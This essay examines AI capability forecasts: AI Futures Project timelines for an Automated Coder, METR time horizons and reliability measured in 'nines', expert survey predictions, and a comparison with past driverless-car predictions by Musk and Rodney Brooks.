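The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's later models forecast a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

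The original model required a particular 80% horizon for the Automated Coder. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

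If the time horizon doubles every four months, shortening the required task length from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by only about six months. Raising Kokotajlo's required success rate on one-year tasks from 80% to 99% would change the date more, delaying it by 18 months under a constant hazard and by 30 months with k = 0.6.

The 80% figure is stricter than it looks, though, because it applies to such long tasks. An agent that completes a 2,000-hour working year 80% of the time would complete an eight-hour day 99.9% of the time with a constant hazard rate, or 99.2% of the time with k = 0.6. Requiring a very long horizon therefore partly means requiring 99% to 99.9% reliability on ordinary work.

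The model is most sensitive to the parameter that controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this parameter, one of the model's 33, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model in the title has eight parameters. Its 99% is the share of research and development that AI automates, which is a measure of breadth, not a success rate.

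By August, the AI Futures Project had come to see the required horizon as a weak basis for a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In their simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every d months from its present value:

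uplift after t months = 1 + (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 is required. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. Present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in an April survey, which would move the forecast to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR experiment, would move it to spring 2030.

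Uplift measures supervised use, but it also depends on reliability. If people have to spend a tenth of the original working time checking and repairing the AI's code, the uplift can't exceed 10, however quickly the AI writes. For an uplift of 20, checking and repair can take at most a twentieth of the original time. Anyone who forecasts a steady exponential trend in uplift therefore assumes that the time spent on checking and repair will shrink as fast as the time spent on writing.

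Forecasts based on uplift, horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. After taking other considerations into account, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

The forecast dates moved again three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of them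 now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

Several methods gave results from February 2027 to mid-2028. They extrapolate quantities like research judgement, uplift and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, but none directly extrapolates how often agents fail. Reliability is included only through the definition, since a company would be unlikely to dismiss its researchers if it still needed people to catch the AI's mistakes. Outsiders also can't fully check the starting point because, according to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its published report.

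In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their group's scenario predicted, which they later raised to about 75% with data to July 2026. By November, AI's contribution to the speed of research, which the group inferred from METR's estimate, was five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. AI can thus be ahead of the scenario in how much it helps researchers and far behind it in how dependably it works alone.

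### A panel's dates for the 80% horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round that ran from April 20 to May 11. For one question, respondents predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

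The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, and it accounted for most of the growth that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year.

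Taken together, the experts' median answers imply that the horizon would take about three years to double between the end of 2026 and 2030, though few individual experts may expect this, because the medians come from separate questions. If the horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months from May, it would have reached eight hours in October 2026. METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of five to seven hours, so the experts' date looks several years late.

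These forecasters were asked about 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, and they still predicted progress that was too slow. Choosing a higher success rate doesn't correct a forecast if the forecaster underestimates how fast every horizon grows.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence are much later. Its definition requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Assuming such an AI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

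The time needed to add nines of reliability can't explain most of the 20 years between the experts' two dates. At 12 to 20 months per nine, 20 years is enough to add 12 to 20 nines, more than an airliner's controls need. The experts must expect progress to slow or breadth to take a long time, since an AI that handles a day of programming could still be poor at many other occupations. The definition gives no success rate for repeated work, so even if an AI met it, we still wouldn't know which of those occupations AI could do unattended.

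### Promises and predictions about driverless cars

In October 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla missed both dates and did not run robotaxis without a safety monitor until January 2026.

The 2019 promise was nearly right about breadth, since some customers had software for city streets by October 2020. But Musk wrongly expected cars to drive safely without supervision almost as soon as they could drive at all.

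A forecast in nines might have done better. Suppose a forecaster in October 2020 had guessed that Tesla's software needed help every 100 miles and had to match human drivers' reliability. The gap would be 3.4 nines, the same as for Google's cars of 2010. At Karpathy's rate of 20 to 30 months per nine, Tesla would close it between mid-2026 and spring 2029. The early end of that range is only a few months after the real date. A guess of ten miles would give 2028 to 2031, which is too late.

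The good result depends a lot on hindsight. Karpathy gave his estimate of two or three nines only in 2025, and anyone who already knows when Tesla removed its monitors can pick a starting guess that fits. Tesla may also have removed them before its cars matched human drivers, in which case the forecast date was right for the wrong reason.

Other executives made failed predictions like Musk's. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made around 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts 18 with dates up to 2025, none of which had come true.

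Brooks made his own dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. Many people thought them very pessimistic at the time. He based them mainly on how slowly new technology had spread during his 42 years in robotics and AI, not on trends in breadth or reliability. He predicted, for example, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028.

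Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared this prediction correct 18 months early. He expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026 and didn't see how it could then grow fivefold in a year. Waymo had reached 13 to 15 metropolitan areas by November, so it would now need to grow three- to fourfold for him to be wrong. He is still likely to be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

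His largest error was in the other direction. He predicted that no major American city would have driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In his January 2025 update, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count it as a miss, partly because remote workers help the cars, which nobody had promised in 2018.

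Brooks has a point about the remote workers. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that replies came late, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. A forecast based on the average need for help would have missed this, because one power cut made hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

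Passengers and investors, though, needed to know when people could ride without a driver, and remote workers brought that date forward. Brooks's stricter definition, like requiring 99.9% reliability for every task in the first table, gives too late a date wherever someone can supply the missing reliability cheaply.

Brooks's predictions are also hard to score against Musk's because of their form. A "no earlier than" date can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who answered "not before 2050" to everything would have a nearly perfect record on driverless cars so far, but the answer wouldn't help anyone know when to expect them. Brooks also set some deadlines, such as a large zone reserved for driverless vehicles in some major city by 2031, and he admits that this prediction is in grave danger of failing.

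He can also be too pessimistic about the near future. In January 2026, he wrote that Tesla was not on track to become a real service. By December, its fleet had driven 10 million autonomous miles.

### Forecasts about agents

Forecasts of AI capability have mostly underestimated progress, whereas the promises about cars overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd says his own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18.

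In 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis within 20 months at most, but the first one without a monitor took 81 months. The difference is consistent with breadth arriving faster than most people predict and unattended use arriving more slowly than its sellers promise. But 18 months of unusually fast progress is one short test, and the same forecasters might look too bold after a slowdown.

In January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between roughly 15 and 40. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up.

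Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

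By November, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. Against that figure, her January forecast was nearly exact and her March correction was about four times too high. The comparison is imprecise because METR measured the 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the same models might score higher on the old ones. Even so, a single noisy measurement would have misled anyone who judged her January forecast in March.

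Cotra extrapolated a 50% horizon, which mixes breadth and reliability. METR ran its tasks repeatedly, so the two can be roughly separated. The suite had 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes but only four reliably. Its breadth on these tasks was therefore 74%, but someone who wanted dependable results could have used it on only 21%. Cotra's forecast could be right about the horizon without predicting when AI would reliably solve the ten tasks that Opus 4.6 solved only sometimes.

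The extent to which Cotra's argument applies to longer projects also depends on reliability. She observes that a month of programming is easier to divide into pieces than an hour of it. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work, though she doubts this will fully work because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole project.

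Much of the argument depends on the word "consistently." A 2,000-hour project consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If agents complete each piece 80% of the time and nobody catches their failures, they would finish the project about once in 260 attempts. To finish it 80% of the time, they would need to complete each piece 99.1% of the time. Agents with an 80% horizon of 80 hours are therefore far from reliably completing a year-long project unattended, unless they can check each piece before building on it.
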